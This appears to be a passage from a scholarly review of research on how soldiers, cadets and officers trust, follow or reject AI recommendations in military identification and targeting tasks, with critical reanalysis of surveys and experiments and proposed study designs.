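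The contrast between Patriot and Aegis supports Builder less than it first appears to. The Navy kept a captain's key and the Army relied on the machine, but an army that prized soldiering skill should have been reluctant to leave identification to a computer. If the Patriot crews' obedience to their manual also counts as support, because loyal servants would obey, then Builder's portrait would fit whatever the Army had done. His predictions are useful only if a researcher fixes them before seeing the results.

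Other cases fit the stereotypes badly. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps used AI to direct artillery strikes as efficiently as the best American unit in recent history, according to a CSET case study quoted by AP, although the Army is stereotyped as the service that cares least about equipment. It is also hard to predict from the Air Force's love of technology how the service will react when a new machine threatens the role of pilots, the people it most admires.

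Cultures also vary within each service. Builder described rivalries among the Navy's aviators, submariners and surface officers. An Army intelligence analyst may have more in common with a Navy analyst than with an Army tank commander, and the two analysts may work in the same joint headquarters. Builder also left out the Marine Corps.

A service's character may be more evident in where it uses AI than in how much AI it accepts. *Evolving Towards Military Innovation* (Neads, Farrell and Galbreath, 2023) describes gradual change in the Australian Army's use of AI. The study examines the organisation, so it cannot show how often an Australian soldier follows a recommendation. But if an army adds AI to its existing work step by step, early users will mostly encounter it in jobs where somebody already thought it would be welcome. High acceptance in those jobs would partly reflect that choice.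 For the same reason, it would be misleading to compare acceptance rates between two services that had introduced AI in different jobs.

### What senior officers say they trust

In October 2023 Lushenko, who teaches at the US Army War College, surveyed officers there and at the Naval War College. These colleges educate the officers from whom the US military will draw its generals and admirals. In *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) reports nearly 100 good responses, which gave him more than 800 ratings. He used a convenience sample, made up of people he could reach, and warns that it does not represent the US military or either service.

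He used a conjoint experiment. Each officer read about a made-up AI technology that US Army forces adopt in a large war against a peer adversary, then rated his or her trust in it from one to five. Officers did this nine times, with a new description each time. A computer randomly varied nine attributes:

- whether the platform was on the ground, in the air or in space
- its purpose, such as strikes or intelligence collection
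- its precision
- how much control people kept
- the number of civilian casualties
- the number of friendly soldiers saved
- its contribution to the mission
- who regulated it
- which other country had adopted it

Because the attributes vary independently, a researcher can isolate the average effect of each. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Across all combinations of the other attributes, technologies with maximum precision averaged 0.70 and those with moderate precision 0.59. The difference, 0.11, is the average marginal component effect of moving from moderate to maximum precision. One point on the original five-point scale equals 0.25 on the new one, so the effect is a little under half a point.

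| Change in the description | Effect on trust, 0–1 scale | Equivalent on the five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest to most civilian casualties | −0.31 | −1.24 |
| Moderate to maximum precision | +0.11 | +0.44 |
| No regulation to international regulation | +0.09 | +0.36 |
| Some human control to full autonomy | −0.09 | −0.36 |
| Strikes to intelligence collection | +0.07 | +0.28 |
| Medium to high contribution to the mission | +0.05 | +0.20 |

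Full autonomy reduced officers' trust most when the technology was for strikes. One officer wanted strike systems to be more than 95 per cent precise if no human could be held accountable for them. Officers also trusted manually operated technology less than technology that shared control with a person. They trusted unregulated technology less than regulated technology, but it made little difference whose rules applied. Average trust was 0.67 under international rules, which Lushenko emphasises, and 0.66 under American ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

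Neither the platform nor the other adopters made a clear difference. The platform result does not rule out an effect of service identity, such as officers favouring machines from their own domain. The options did not include a ship and the imaginary users always belonged to the Army, so naval officers were always judging another service's equipment. Lushenko discusses the officers as one group and does not say whether those at Carlisle and Newport differed. The college would in any case be a poor proxy for service, because both colleges also teach officers from other services.

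Lushenko presents his findings as evidence against scholars who say that soldiers defer to machines without thinking. The findings show that senior officers do not express blind trust when they have time to reflect, but they do not show whether those officers would defer in practice. He told officers in the survey how precise a technology was and how many people had died, but somebody weighing a live recommendation usually knows neither. He acknowledges that the survey could not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a crisis.

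It is also doubtful that the ratings measure trust in his sense, which is a willingness to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect on the ratings, but a system can work as expected and still kill civilians. Some officers may have been rating whether they approved of the technology.

Officers' approval of a technology can differ from their trust in it. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) describes another experiment at the same colleges in the same month, which asked about approval and trust separately. Lushenko assigned officers to four kinds of AI-enabled warfare or to a baseline group. Trust was 18.8 per cent lower than the baseline when AI made strategic decisions under machine oversight, and 10.5 per cent lower when it assisted strategic decisions under human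 oversight. When machines directed people on the battlefield, officers supported the technology more than they trusted it.

He suspects that they felt obliged to support it. He said on an Army War College podcast, *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, that senior officers had been "enculturated to support capabilities they don't trust", because their superiors keep describing AI as decisive. If he is right, culture shapes what officers say about AI as well as what they think of it, and a survey that measures only support will overstate their trust.

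### Cadets and their future commanders

Lushenko repeated the conjoint experiment in November 2023 with nearly 500 members of the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains students at American universities to become officers, and collected more than 4,000 ratings. He reports in *Trust but verify* that the cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to use less accurate systems, and so to accept more misidentified targets in return for success, especially when those systems contributed most to the mission.

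The gap could come from culture, if two decades of service teach officers to be wary. It could also come from age, combat experience or who stays in the military long enough to reach a war college. A single survey of each group cannot separate these causes. Following the same cadets through their careers would help, as would comparing future soldiers with future sailors before they serve.

*Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (Lushenko and Sparrow, 2024) questions the common assumption that junior personnel will simply trust AI. On the podcast, Lushenko said their research suggested that cadets could be trained to trust machines that direct people in battle about as much as they already trusted AI for strategic decisions. Sparrow warned against deferring to young people just because they grew up with computers. He said they may have learned from familiarity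 that the old fears were silly, or they may have become less critical than they should be.

### Ground controllers and drones

A ground controller who calls in an air strike near his own unit can die if the aircraft hits the wrong place. Between 2014 and early 2015, Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed about 450 people from all the services who direct such strikes (joint terminal attack controllers) or help find targets (joint fires observers). Almost 90 per cent preferred a crewed aircraft to a drone when the enemy was close and the risk of friendly fire was high.

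Macdonald and Schneider (2018), in *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, distinguish confidence, the belief that a drone can do the job, from trust, the willingness to use one. A controller may have confidence in drones without trusting them. Their data did not support their expectation that experience turns confidence into trust. Neither service in Iraq or Afghanistan nor having directed an armed drone in combat made a significant difference. Controllers who had worked with drones more than average preferred them slightly more often, but the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.308). Those who had talked to drone crews more than average were about twice as likely to prefer drones or to have no preference, but this was not significant either (p = 0.1146).

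The controllers' preference was strong and appeared across many demographic groups. Occupation could explain this at least as well as service, because everyone in the sample did similar work and faced similar danger. Some controllers apparently wanted a pilot who shared the risk.

Controllers also had practical reasons to prefer a pilot in the cockpit. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2018) pointed to the drone pilot's "soda straw" view, which shows a small area sharply but little of what surrounds it. Worrying about that is a reasonable judgement about the equipment. In War on the Rocks, Jon Askonas and Colby Howard objected that none of the people Macdonald and Schneider quoted referred to actual experience with drones.

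*Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018), whose authors included senior Predator and Reaper pilots, objects that fires observers are not certified to control air strikes, and that about half of the Marine Corps' controllers are aircrew from crewed aircraft. It also compares what controllers said with records of what they had done. In the fighting against Islamic State at Sirte in Libya, more than 70 per cent of Reaper strikes were "danger close", some within 25 metres of friendly forces.

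These authors had an obvious interest in defending their own community, and the records are harder to interpret than they suggest. The Sirte figure gives the share of Reaper strikes that were close to friendly forces, but measuring preference would require the share of close strikes that controllers assigned to Reapers. Predators and Reapers flew a third of the Air Force's sorties in the Middle East but delivered only about 7 per cent of its strikes in 2015. A sceptic could read that gap as distrust, though fighters also carry more weapons. Anderson and colleagues instead emphasise that the drones helped with 81 per cent of the Air Force's strikes, often by finding targets for other aircraft. A controller's choice also depends on which aircraft is overhead and whether its bomb is too big for the street. The Reaper's small missile suited city fighting, so controllers could have used it often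 even if they preferred a crewed aircraft.

Trust in drones, however well measured, is a poor guide to trust in algorithmic advice. The Reaper has a human crew, who talk to the controller by radio much as a fighter pilot does. The controller is choosing who will carry out a strike, not judging a machine's claim that a truck is hostile. He could distrust remote pilots and readily accept an algorithm's target list, or the reverse. Macdonald and Schneider's distinction still applies to algorithmic advice, since a soldier may believe that software is usually right and still refuse to risk his unit by relying on it.

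### The missing comparison between services

None of these studies compared what soldiers, sailors and airmen did when given the same system and task. Lushenko asked for ratings of imaginary technologies, and Macdonald and Schneider asked which aircraft people preferred. The West Point experiment recorded whether people followed a recommendation, but the only soldiers in it were Army cadets. The main evidence that services differ in how they respond to advice therefore comes from manuals and accidents.

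A fairer test would use identical software and include some wrong recommendations, but it would need more people than Lushenko had. Suppose that 8 per cent of one service's operators and 16 per cent of the other's would follow a wrong recommendation. If each person received one, researchers would need roughly 260 people from each service for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to recruit from the same occupations in both services, because Navy pilots and Army gunners could differ for reasons unrelated to their service.

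## Military education and the calibration of trust

Kahn and colleagues' West Point experiment compared future Army officers with civilians, though it cannot show how the services differ. They found that the cadets switched to an algorithm's wrong advice less than half as often as civilians of similar age and schooling. It is less clear whether the cadets' education at West Point caused the difference.

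### The aircraft task

In May 2025 the director of a compulsory international relations course at West Point emailed 529 cadets and offered a bonus of 0.1 per cent of the course's points for completing a survey, which 236 finished. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university. These civilians had taken part in a larger survey across nine countries in 2022, which Horowitz and Kahn (2023) describe in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*.

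The researchers had reasons to expect either group to do better. Officers who feel pressed for time, or who doubt their own senses on a fast-moving battlefield, might rely on a machine. But cadets expect to use such machines in combat, which gives them a reason to learn where the machines fail.

Participants identified pictures of aircraft as friendly or enemy, using a guide to three features: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They began with five untimed practice pictures and received feedback after each answer. In the ten scored rounds that followed, part of the aircraft was hidden and participants had ten or seven seconds to answer. They could still see enough to work out the right answer in the five easier rounds, but a whole feature could be missing in the harder ones.

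After giving their first answer, participants usually received a recommendation from a "team member", either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The survey described this adviser either as having had "extensive testing and training" on such aircraft or as still in testing. Participants could then keep their answer or change it. A computer randomly chose the adviser, the description and whether the advice was right. In about one round in nine, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

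| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice ("automation bias") | 3.9% (20 of 516 trials) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Did not switch to right AI advice ("algorithm aversion") | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |
| Switching rate, well-tested adviser | 0.085 | 0.117 |
| Switching rate, adviser still in testing | 0.046 | 0.114 |
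| Predicted rate of following wrong AI advice, after adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The difference in automation bias is too large to attribute to chance, while the difference in "aversion" is negligible. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, but whether it was a person or an algorithm made little difference to them. The young civilians barely responded to either description. The switching rates need some caution because the paper's summary tables give overall rates of 0.14 for cadets and 0.23 for the public, about twice those in its text, without explaining why. The ratio between the groups is similar in the tables and the text.

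The researchers asked cadets and the public about seven statements on AI and, for each, subtracted the percentage who disagreed from the percentage who agreed. Cadets scored higher than the public on AI being exciting (79.5 against 61.6) and on AI being dangerous (36.2 against 16.2), but lower on AI being more accurate than humans (minus 6.9 against 26.6). Cadets could evidently like the technology and still doubt that it was more accurate than humans.

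### What the percentages count

Kahn and colleagues write that they tested for automation bias by selecting easy rounds in which the algorithm contradicted the participant's first answer. Their totals suggest that they instead divided by all easy rounds with AI advice. Each person played five easy rounds, and an algorithm gave advice in four of the nine conditions, which gives about 524 such rounds for the cadets (236 × 5 × 4/9) and 1,560 for the public. The reported totals, 516 and 1,592, are close to these estimates.

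Only about half of the rounds with AI advice should have contradicted the participant's first answer, however skilled the participant was, because the advice was right about half the time. If a cadet is right 77 per cent of the time, wrong advice contradicts him in 77 per cent of the rounds where it appears and right advice in 23 per cent, which averages 50 per cent. The totals for rounds with contradicting advice would then have been about 262 and 780. The published percentages therefore seem likely to cover all easy rounds with AI advice, although the researchers do not say so.

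If so, the advice was wrong in about half the rounds in each total and right in the other half, and the rates look different when each kind of error is divided by only the rounds in which it could occur.

| | Share of all counted trials | Share of trials with that kind of advice (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Cadets: switched to wrong advice | 3.9% | 8% |
| Public: switched to wrong advice | 9.0% | 18% |
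| Cadets: did not switch to right advice | 44.4% | 89% |
| Public: did not switch to right advice | 45.1% | 90% |

The estimates for wrong advice are almost the same as the adjusted figures, so adjusting for age, sex and the other characteristics seems to have changed little. The gap between cadets and civilians remains with or without the adjustment.

The "aversion" figures, which have cadets rejecting correct advice nine times out of ten, are less credible. Kahn and colleagues defined following the advice as switching to it, so they may have counted cadets as averse when the algorithm agreed with a correct answer the cadets had already given. The algorithm gave correct advice in about 258 of the cadets' rounds. If cadets were as accurate in those rounds as during practice, they already agreed with the advice in about 199 and disagreed in about 59. They switched in about 29, which leaves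 about 30 real rejections among the 229 cases of "aversion".

The same calculation for the public gives about 304 rejections in 382 disagreements, or 80 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for the cadets. On these figures, the cadets were much less averse. But participants' accuracy may have changed by the scored rounds, which had a time limit and hidden features and came after participants had learned from feedback. If accuracy fell to 60 per cent among the cadets and rose to 65 per cent among the public, both groups would have rejected correct advice in 72 per cent of disagreements. The published totals are not detailed enough to show which estimate is closer to the truth.

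Kahn and colleagues infer from the near-identical percentages that whatever protects cadets from wrong advice does not make them more willing to accept correct advice. They also report that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. Neither finding is reliable if most of the participants classed as "averse" agreed with the machine's advice.

### Was it the education?

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presents the result as an effect of training, but the paper itself acknowledges that the comparison cannot prove that training made the difference. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers and a former Pentagon official, told the outlet that the study suggests such training "could be effective", and that the cadets' training was probably not representative of the military as a whole.

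Skill at the task is an obvious alternative explanation. With only two possible answers, guessing is right half the time, so the public's 52 per cent in practice was barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by deferring to an algorithm with "extensive testing", so it seems harsh to call this a bias. A cadet who can read the wing tips can weigh the advice against their own judgement.

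The design also favours people who stick to their answers. The well-tested adviser was right no more often than the one still in testing, and participants could not have known this. Advice that is right half the time on a question with two answers contains no information, so anyone who could identify aircraft at all did best to ignore it. The cadets' greater response to the testing label was sensible, given what they were told, but it could not have made them more accurate. The experiment also could not test calibrated reliance, because the advisers' reliability never varied.

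Still, the cadets did more than stubbornly stick to their first answers. On the estimates above, they switched to right advice in about 11 per cent of the rounds that offered it, close to the public's 10 per cent, but they switched to wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. They seem to have looked at the picture again. An air-defence crew needs that habit, but somebody could acquire it from map reading, an engineering degree or caring about the result.

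Kahn and colleagues tried to control for skill by including practice scores in their model, along with AI background, trust in AI, age and sex. Practice scores did not predict errors, but this may not rule out an effect of skill. The model probably covered every easy round with wrong advice, including those in which the participant had already made the same mistake as the algorithm. (Its 870 observations fit this, once people with missing answers are removed.) A skilled person is right at first more often and so has more chances to abandon a right answer for the algorithm's wrong one, but is less likely to do so each time. These two effects could cancel out.

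AI background did not predict errors either, once the model controlled for whether a person was at West Point. Cadets had more of this background than civilians, with an average score of 0.41 against 0.25. If lessons about AI explained the gap in errors, one would expect some sign of it here. The index is crude, though, and may miss what an officer needs to know.

The two groups differed in other ways too. West Point selects its students. The cadet sample was 72 per cent male, compared with 43 per cent of the civilians, and 59 per cent of the cadets had a background in science or engineering, compared with 36 per cent of the civilians. The civilians came from nine countries, and the model did not control for nationality. Fewer than half of the cadets who received the email took part, and those who did may have been more conscientious than the rest.

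The three years between the surveys also make the groups harder to compare, because ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and gave many people their first experience of a machine that could be fluent and wrong. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology, and that the average person still knows little about AI. The first point is fair for the identification task itself, but the experiment measured how people treat an algorithm's advice, and that could well have changed. They also argue that the cadets' training is the most important difference between the groups, but this assumes what the comparison would have to show.

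### When a little knowledge increases reliance

A short course on AI might even make over-reliance worse. Horowitz and Kahn designed the nine-country survey partly to test this, and published the results in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024. They started from the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know little about a subject overrate their grasp of it. People who know nothing about AI may be wary of it. After a little exposure, they feel they understand it but cannot yet tell where it will fail. They learn when to check its output only once they know more. Reliance should therefore rise at first and then fall as knowledge grows.

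Horowitz and Kahn gave the same aircraft task to about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: the United States, Australia, three in Asia (China, Japan and South Korea) and four in Europe (Britain, France, Russia and Sweden). The Russian and Chinese samples covered only city dwellers. They scored each person's AI background from 0 to 1. Two quiz questions about how AI works made up a fifth of the score. Familiarity with AI, such as having read about or studied it, made up two-fifths, and experience of programming and AI applications made up the rest. They then estimated how often people at each level would change their answer after advice from an algorithm.

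| | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Quiz knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined AI background | 20% | 25% | 16% |

All four measures rise and then fall, as the theory predicted. But they include every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong. A person who switches 25 per cent of the time is not necessarily more biased than one who switches 16 per cent of the time, because he may have had more mistakes to correct. Horowitz and Kahn also compared switches from a wrong answer to a right one with switches from right to wrong, among people who did badly during practice. The share of these switches that were improvements rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as AI background increased. This is better evidence for education than the curve is, because it shows people with more background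 judging better when to take the advice.

Very few participants are at the right-hand end of the curve, and only 25 of the 9,016 answered both quiz questions completely. Horowitz and Kahn's published coefficients also imply that the 16 per cent for combined background applies to a perfect score of 1, which nobody achieved. At 0.9, about the highest score in the sample, the same coefficients give roughly 19 per cent, close to the 20 per cent at the bottom of the scale. The evidence that reliance rises with a little knowledge is therefore stronger than the evidence that it falls again with expertise.

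Kahn and colleagues place the cadets further along this curve than the civilians, towards good calibration. That placement depends on where switching peaks. In the raw averages, it peaked at a score of a little over 0.2, which would put the average cadet, at 0.41, well past the peak. In the statistical model, it peaks at about 0.42, which would put the average cadet roughly at the peak. The comparison is also rough because the later study weighted the three parts of the score equally and added a question about degrees.

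Neither AI background nor skill seems enough by itself to explain the cadets' behaviour. According to the summary tables, they changed their answers in 14 per cent of the rounds with advice, which is lower than the curve predicts for any score that people actually achieved. In the nine-country survey, people who got no practice pictures right switched more than 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, and those who got all five right still switched 18 per cent of the time. AI background and skill together might explain the cadets' figure, military training in general might also have contributed, or the cadets may just have been paying more attention.

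In the nine-country survey, people with above-average trust in AI relied on the algorithm considerably more when the survey described it as well tested. The description made much less difference to people with below-average trust. Instructors who explain a system's test record may therefore persuade students who already trust AI but have little effect on sceptics.

### What West Point teaches about AI

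According to West Point's *Advancing Military Leadership in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, all first-year cadets, beginning with the Class of 2029, take AI105, an introduction to computing, cyberspace and AI. In CY305, a later compulsory course, they use generative AI in projects about new technology in war. Cadets not studying engineering can choose a three-course sequence in which they learn to program, clean and analyse data, and build AI models. The academy also offers a minor in AI, which covers neural networks and the ethics of using AI.

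Most of this came too late for the cadets in the experiment, who were surveyed in May 2025. AI105 replaced an older computing course, CY105, in the first term of the 2025–26 academic year, according to West Point's *GY30 Appendix Substantive Changes Class of 2030* (2026). The minor and the three-course sequence both start with the Class of 2028, according to that document and West Point's *GY29 Redbook Appendix A* (2025). The cadets' average age was almost 23, so few if any of them can have completed either.

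The cadets had probably taken CY105. West Point Association of Graduates' *Embracing the Future* describes it as a compulsory course, usually taken in the first year, with lessons on the strengths and weaknesses of AI and on its social, ethical and military consequences. The academy had also made "The Human and the Machine" its theme for 2024–25. If AI education did produce the result, a modest amount was enough. But it is at least as plausible that the cadets had learned to check things in other courses and in field training, or before they arrived.

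The new curriculum has two aims that may conflict. West Point wants graduates who think critically about AI, but it also describes CY305 as building their confidence by showing how AI lowers barriers and speeds up work. A cadet who has mainly experienced a chatbot helping him finish a project could end up near the peak of Horowitz and Kahn's curve. That will depend on how often the course makes him find the chatbot's mistakes.

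Officers can also understand AI in general without knowing how far to trust a particular system on a particular day. An officer who can explain how a neural network learns may not know that the data link feeding his display has failed. A Patriot crew in 2003 would have gained more from hearing about the system's known faults than from a term of programming. A course can teach officers to ask about such faults, but this only helps if someone in their unit knows the answer.

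Outside the academy, AI education is less uniform. The Army's staff college for mid-career officers offers its AI Basics course as an elective, according to the U.S. Army's *New Army Command and General Staff College course creates AI sharpshooters*. One instructor, Lieutenant Colonel Timothy Williams, compares understanding AI with understanding how a rifle works. The officers who sign up are presumably already interested in AI, so comparing them with their classmates afterwards would show little about what the course taught them.

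### A design that would isolate education

AI105 would suit a randomised experiment, since roughly 1,200 cadets take it each year, according to the West Point Association of Graduates' *Spring Newsletter 2026* (2026). The academy could use a lottery to assign half of them to the course in the autumn and half in the spring. Researchers would test everyone on arrival and again in January, when only the first half had taken it. Both halves would have had the same selection, military training and exposure to news about AI, so a difference between them in January would come from the course or from chance.

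There would be just enough cadets for the study. If the course cut the rate of following wrong advice from 8 to 4 per cent, researchers would need about 550 cadets in each half to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, assuming each cadet was tested once. Testing each cadet several times would reduce the number needed, but teaching them in classes would increase it, because cadets who share an instructor tend to respond similarly.

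The test would need changes. All the cadets should first practise identifying aircraft until they reach the same standard, so that researchers do not mistake skill for scepticism. One algorithm should be right, say, 90 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent, and both should be described honestly to the cadets, so that trusting the better one more is correct. Researchers should count only the rounds in which the advice contradicts the cadet's first answer, and report the results for right and wrong advice separately. Some rounds should contain an enemy aircraft that the software fails to flag, to test for errors of omission.

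A positive result would not show which part of the course had worked. To test this, researchers could have a third group spend the same hours on checking evidence and making decisions under pressure, with no mention of AI. If that group improved as much as the cadets in AI105, the Army could teach the habit of checking without teaching much computer science. If only the AI105 group learned to favour the 90 per cent algorithm over the 60 per cent one, knowledge of AI would explain the improvement.

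The lottery would measure the effect of one course, whereas Kahn and colleagues are interested in the whole of a West Point education. To study that, researchers could test new cadets before basic training and again shortly before graduation, and test civilian students at comparable universities on the same dates. If the cadets already did better in the first test, selection would explain part of the gap in the 2026 paper. If the gap widened over four years, that would suggest the academy had an effect, but not which part of its teaching was responsible. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with sergeants, older officers and other branches. Testing graduates again after two or three years in a unit would be particularly useful, because exercises and superiors there may reward something quite different from what they learned in class.

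## Why soldiers reject or ignore algorithmic advice

In one experiment, West Point cadets usually kept their first answer when an algorithm contradicted it, but the experiment could not show why. The reason matters because a refusal can be a careful decision or a reflex. Suppose a targeting system recommends a strike on a house and the officer in charge declines. He may have seen children enter the house ten minutes earlier. He may have looked at the video and seen nothing that resembles a weapon. After years of similar work, he may feel that the recommendation is wrong but be unable to say why. Or he may think the system is probably right but not want to be held responsible for the deaths if it is wrong.

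| Reason for refusing | When it improves decisions | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Contrary evidence | The evidence does not come from the same faulty source as the advice | He accepts the advice once the evidence turns out to be false |
| Trust in his own senses | He can see the object clearly and knows what it looks like | He accepts more advice when the picture is poor |
| Professional intuition | He has handled many similar cases and learned how they ended | Veterans catch more of the system's errors than novices do |
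| Fear of responsibility for harm | The possible harm justifies waiting for better information | He accepts more advice when a superior signs for the decision |

A soldier may ignore advice with none of these reasons in mind if he has stopped reading the labels, perhaps because an earlier one was wrong. Lushenko warns that distrust can also have the opposite effect, leading sceptical personnel to intervene so constantly in a system's work that it loses its benefits.

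### When intuition is reliable

Daniel Kahneman studied errors of judgement, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and other professionals who decide well under pressure. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the two psychologists agreed that intuition is reliable only when the same cues tend to precede the same outcomes and the person has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Confidence alone does not make an intuition reliable. In the 1950s, Kahneman and his team assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army by watching them tackle an obstacle together. The officer school later reported that the team's predictions were barely better than guesses, but the team felt just as confident about the next group.

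Klein's *Sources of Power* (1998) describes how Michael Riley, an officer on the British destroyer HMS Gloucester during the 1991 Gulf War, saw a radar contact that he felt sure was an Iraqi missile, although American aircraft returning from raids looked much the same on his screen. The ship shot it down, and he was right, but he could not explain how he had known. Klein concluded that the missile was flying lower than the aircraft did, so it first appeared on the radar further from the coast, and that Riley had noticed this without realising it. He had learned the usual pattern by watching many aircraft return that way. The case is also famous because he was right, and if the contact had been an aircraft, it would now be an example of friendly fire.

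An officer reviewing a list of recommended strikes gets much less feedback to learn from. If he refuses a strike, he may never find out whether the target was genuine. If he approves it, his side may be unable to inspect the rubble. The enemy also changes its habits once it suspects someone has noticed them. A soldier with excellent intuition about radar tracks can therefore have poor intuition about whether a man's phone calls mark him as a fighter, yet feel equally sure of both judgements.

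Irregular situations are difficult for software too, especially if it was trained on data from an earlier phase of the war. But Kahneman and Klein noted that simple statistical rules often beat experts when cues are weak, because the rules apply those cues consistently. An officer who gets poor feedback on his judgements has no particular reason to prefer his own hunch to the machine's recommendation.

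### Trainees who trusted their own eyes

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, reports a test of 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in Canberra in August and September 2024. Each trainee played a gunner operating a remote weapon from a shelter 500 metres away. The gunner was protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission and could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Each clip lasted about 20 seconds and showed a person producing either a firearm or a harmless object. The trainee clicked to shoot or let the clip run out.

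The researchers made 24 clips, and each trainee saw 12. Some clips had text labels like those produced by object-detection software, which could be right or wrong. In the first round, 54 trainees watched clear footage, and the labels made no detectable difference to their decisions. The researchers suspected the weapons were too easy to see, so they darkened and blurred the clips for another 27 trainees. The labels still made no detectable difference.

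| Share of correct decisions | Right label | Wrong label | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear footage (54 trainees) | 78.6% | 75.9% | 78.2% |
| Blurred footage (27 trainees) | 69.4% | 72.2% | 66.7% |
| Both rounds together (estimated) | 76% | 75% | 74% |

The researchers report these percentages for one of their two sets of clips, but the percentages average exactly to the overall rates, so they almost certainly cover both sets.

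A sample this small could miss a real effect. Assuming every decision is independent, the margin of error on the difference between right and wrong labels is about seven percentage points for the two rounds together and about 12 points for the blurred round alone, where labels were most likely to help.

The trainees had good reason to ignore the labels. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues point out in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* that the briefing warned trainees that labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them altogether. The experiment used equal numbers of right and wrong labels, so the labels were as uninformative as the advice in the West Point task. If each trainee saw four right and four wrong labels in random order, more than nine in ten would have seen a wrong one among the first three. Many reported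 that they stopped trusting the system after its first mistake.

Trainees who ignored these labels were therefore relying on them only as much as their accuracy warranted, and the experiment cannot show what trainees would do with labels that were nearly always right. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest making the labels 80 per cent reliable next time. They also note that some trainees felt no urgency and so had plenty of time to look for themselves.

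However, the trainees sometimes misjudged what they saw for themselves. One harmless object was an oddly shaped camera. The researchers' statistical model implies that, when the person holding it wore military clothing and the label was wrong, about 68 per cent of trainees fired in the clear footage and about 80 per cent in the blurred footage. A correct label would have been most useful here, but the model assumes that labels have the same effect on every object, so it cannot show whether a correct label stopped anyone from shooting the person with the camera.

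Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude that the trainees hesitated to shoot. They report that, in clear footage, trainees were right 96 per cent of the time when they should have held fire and 69 per cent of the time when they should have shot. But the first figure cannot be correct if most trainees shot the person with the camera. More likely, 96 per cent of decisions to hold fire were right, compared with 69 per cent of decisions to shoot, which would mean the trainees fired too readily.

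Most of the 81 participants felt they had made the right decision even when they had not, and they were more confident with the blurred footage than with the clear. Little of this confidence can have come from practice, because only 10 had ever operated a remote weapon and four reported combat experience. They lacked the long practice and feedback that Kahneman and Klein considered necessary to justify an expert's confidence.

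The trainees' reports of how the labels affected them did not match their decisions. With blurred footage, 45 per cent said that a wrong label had negatively affected their decision, up from 34 per cent with clear footage. Yet their decisions were no worse with wrong labels than with right ones. A label may have made them uneasy, or made them look harder, without changing whether they fired. Asking soldiers only how much a system influenced them would not have revealed this mismatch.

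Civilians also avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it has outperformed a human forecaster, according to a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey that Dobos and colleagues cite. Military training may have added to the trainees' distrust. Most of them already knew the Red Card, a pocket card that lists the Australian Army's conditions for opening fire, and a gunner who has learned to identify hostile intent personally may not accept an algorithm's label as a substitute. But no civilians took part in the experiment, so it cannot separate the effect of such training from people's ordinary trust in their own eyes. The published models also do not compare the 31 air force, 27 army and 23 navy trainees, and these groups were probably too small for a useful comparison.

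### Strikes recommended by a machine or an officer

A targeting officer often cannot check a recommendation by looking, because it rests on intelligence he did not collect. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky approximated this work by building a detailed replica of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting and running two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The University of Haifa's project outline, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes a plan to have participants assess simulated targets using intelligence from either AI or human analysts, but does not predict which source they would favour.

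Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants approved strikes more readily on intelligence from human officers than on intelligence from the AI system, especially when collateral damage, the expected harm to civilians, was high. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias. His summary doesn't give the size of the difference or the level of expected harm that counted as high. The difference could be modest, because an experiment on this scale can detect fairly small ones. If 1,000 people were split evenly between the two sources and made one decision each, the experiment would usually detect a gap of about nine percentage points.

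Soldiers who approve fewer strikes when a machine recommends them are not necessarily rejecting correct advice. Suppose that participants see 100 recommendations, of which 80 identify genuine military targets and 20 are mistaken. They approve 70 when an officer makes the recommendations and 60 when a machine makes the same ones. Distrust of the machine has improved their decisions if all ten extra refusals concern mistaken targets, but it is algorithm aversion if all ten concern genuine ones. The approval rate is the same in both cases, so it cannot distinguish between them. Participants could also show automation bias while approving fewer of the machine's strikes than the officer's, if the 60 approvals include several mistaken targets that they would have caught with more care.

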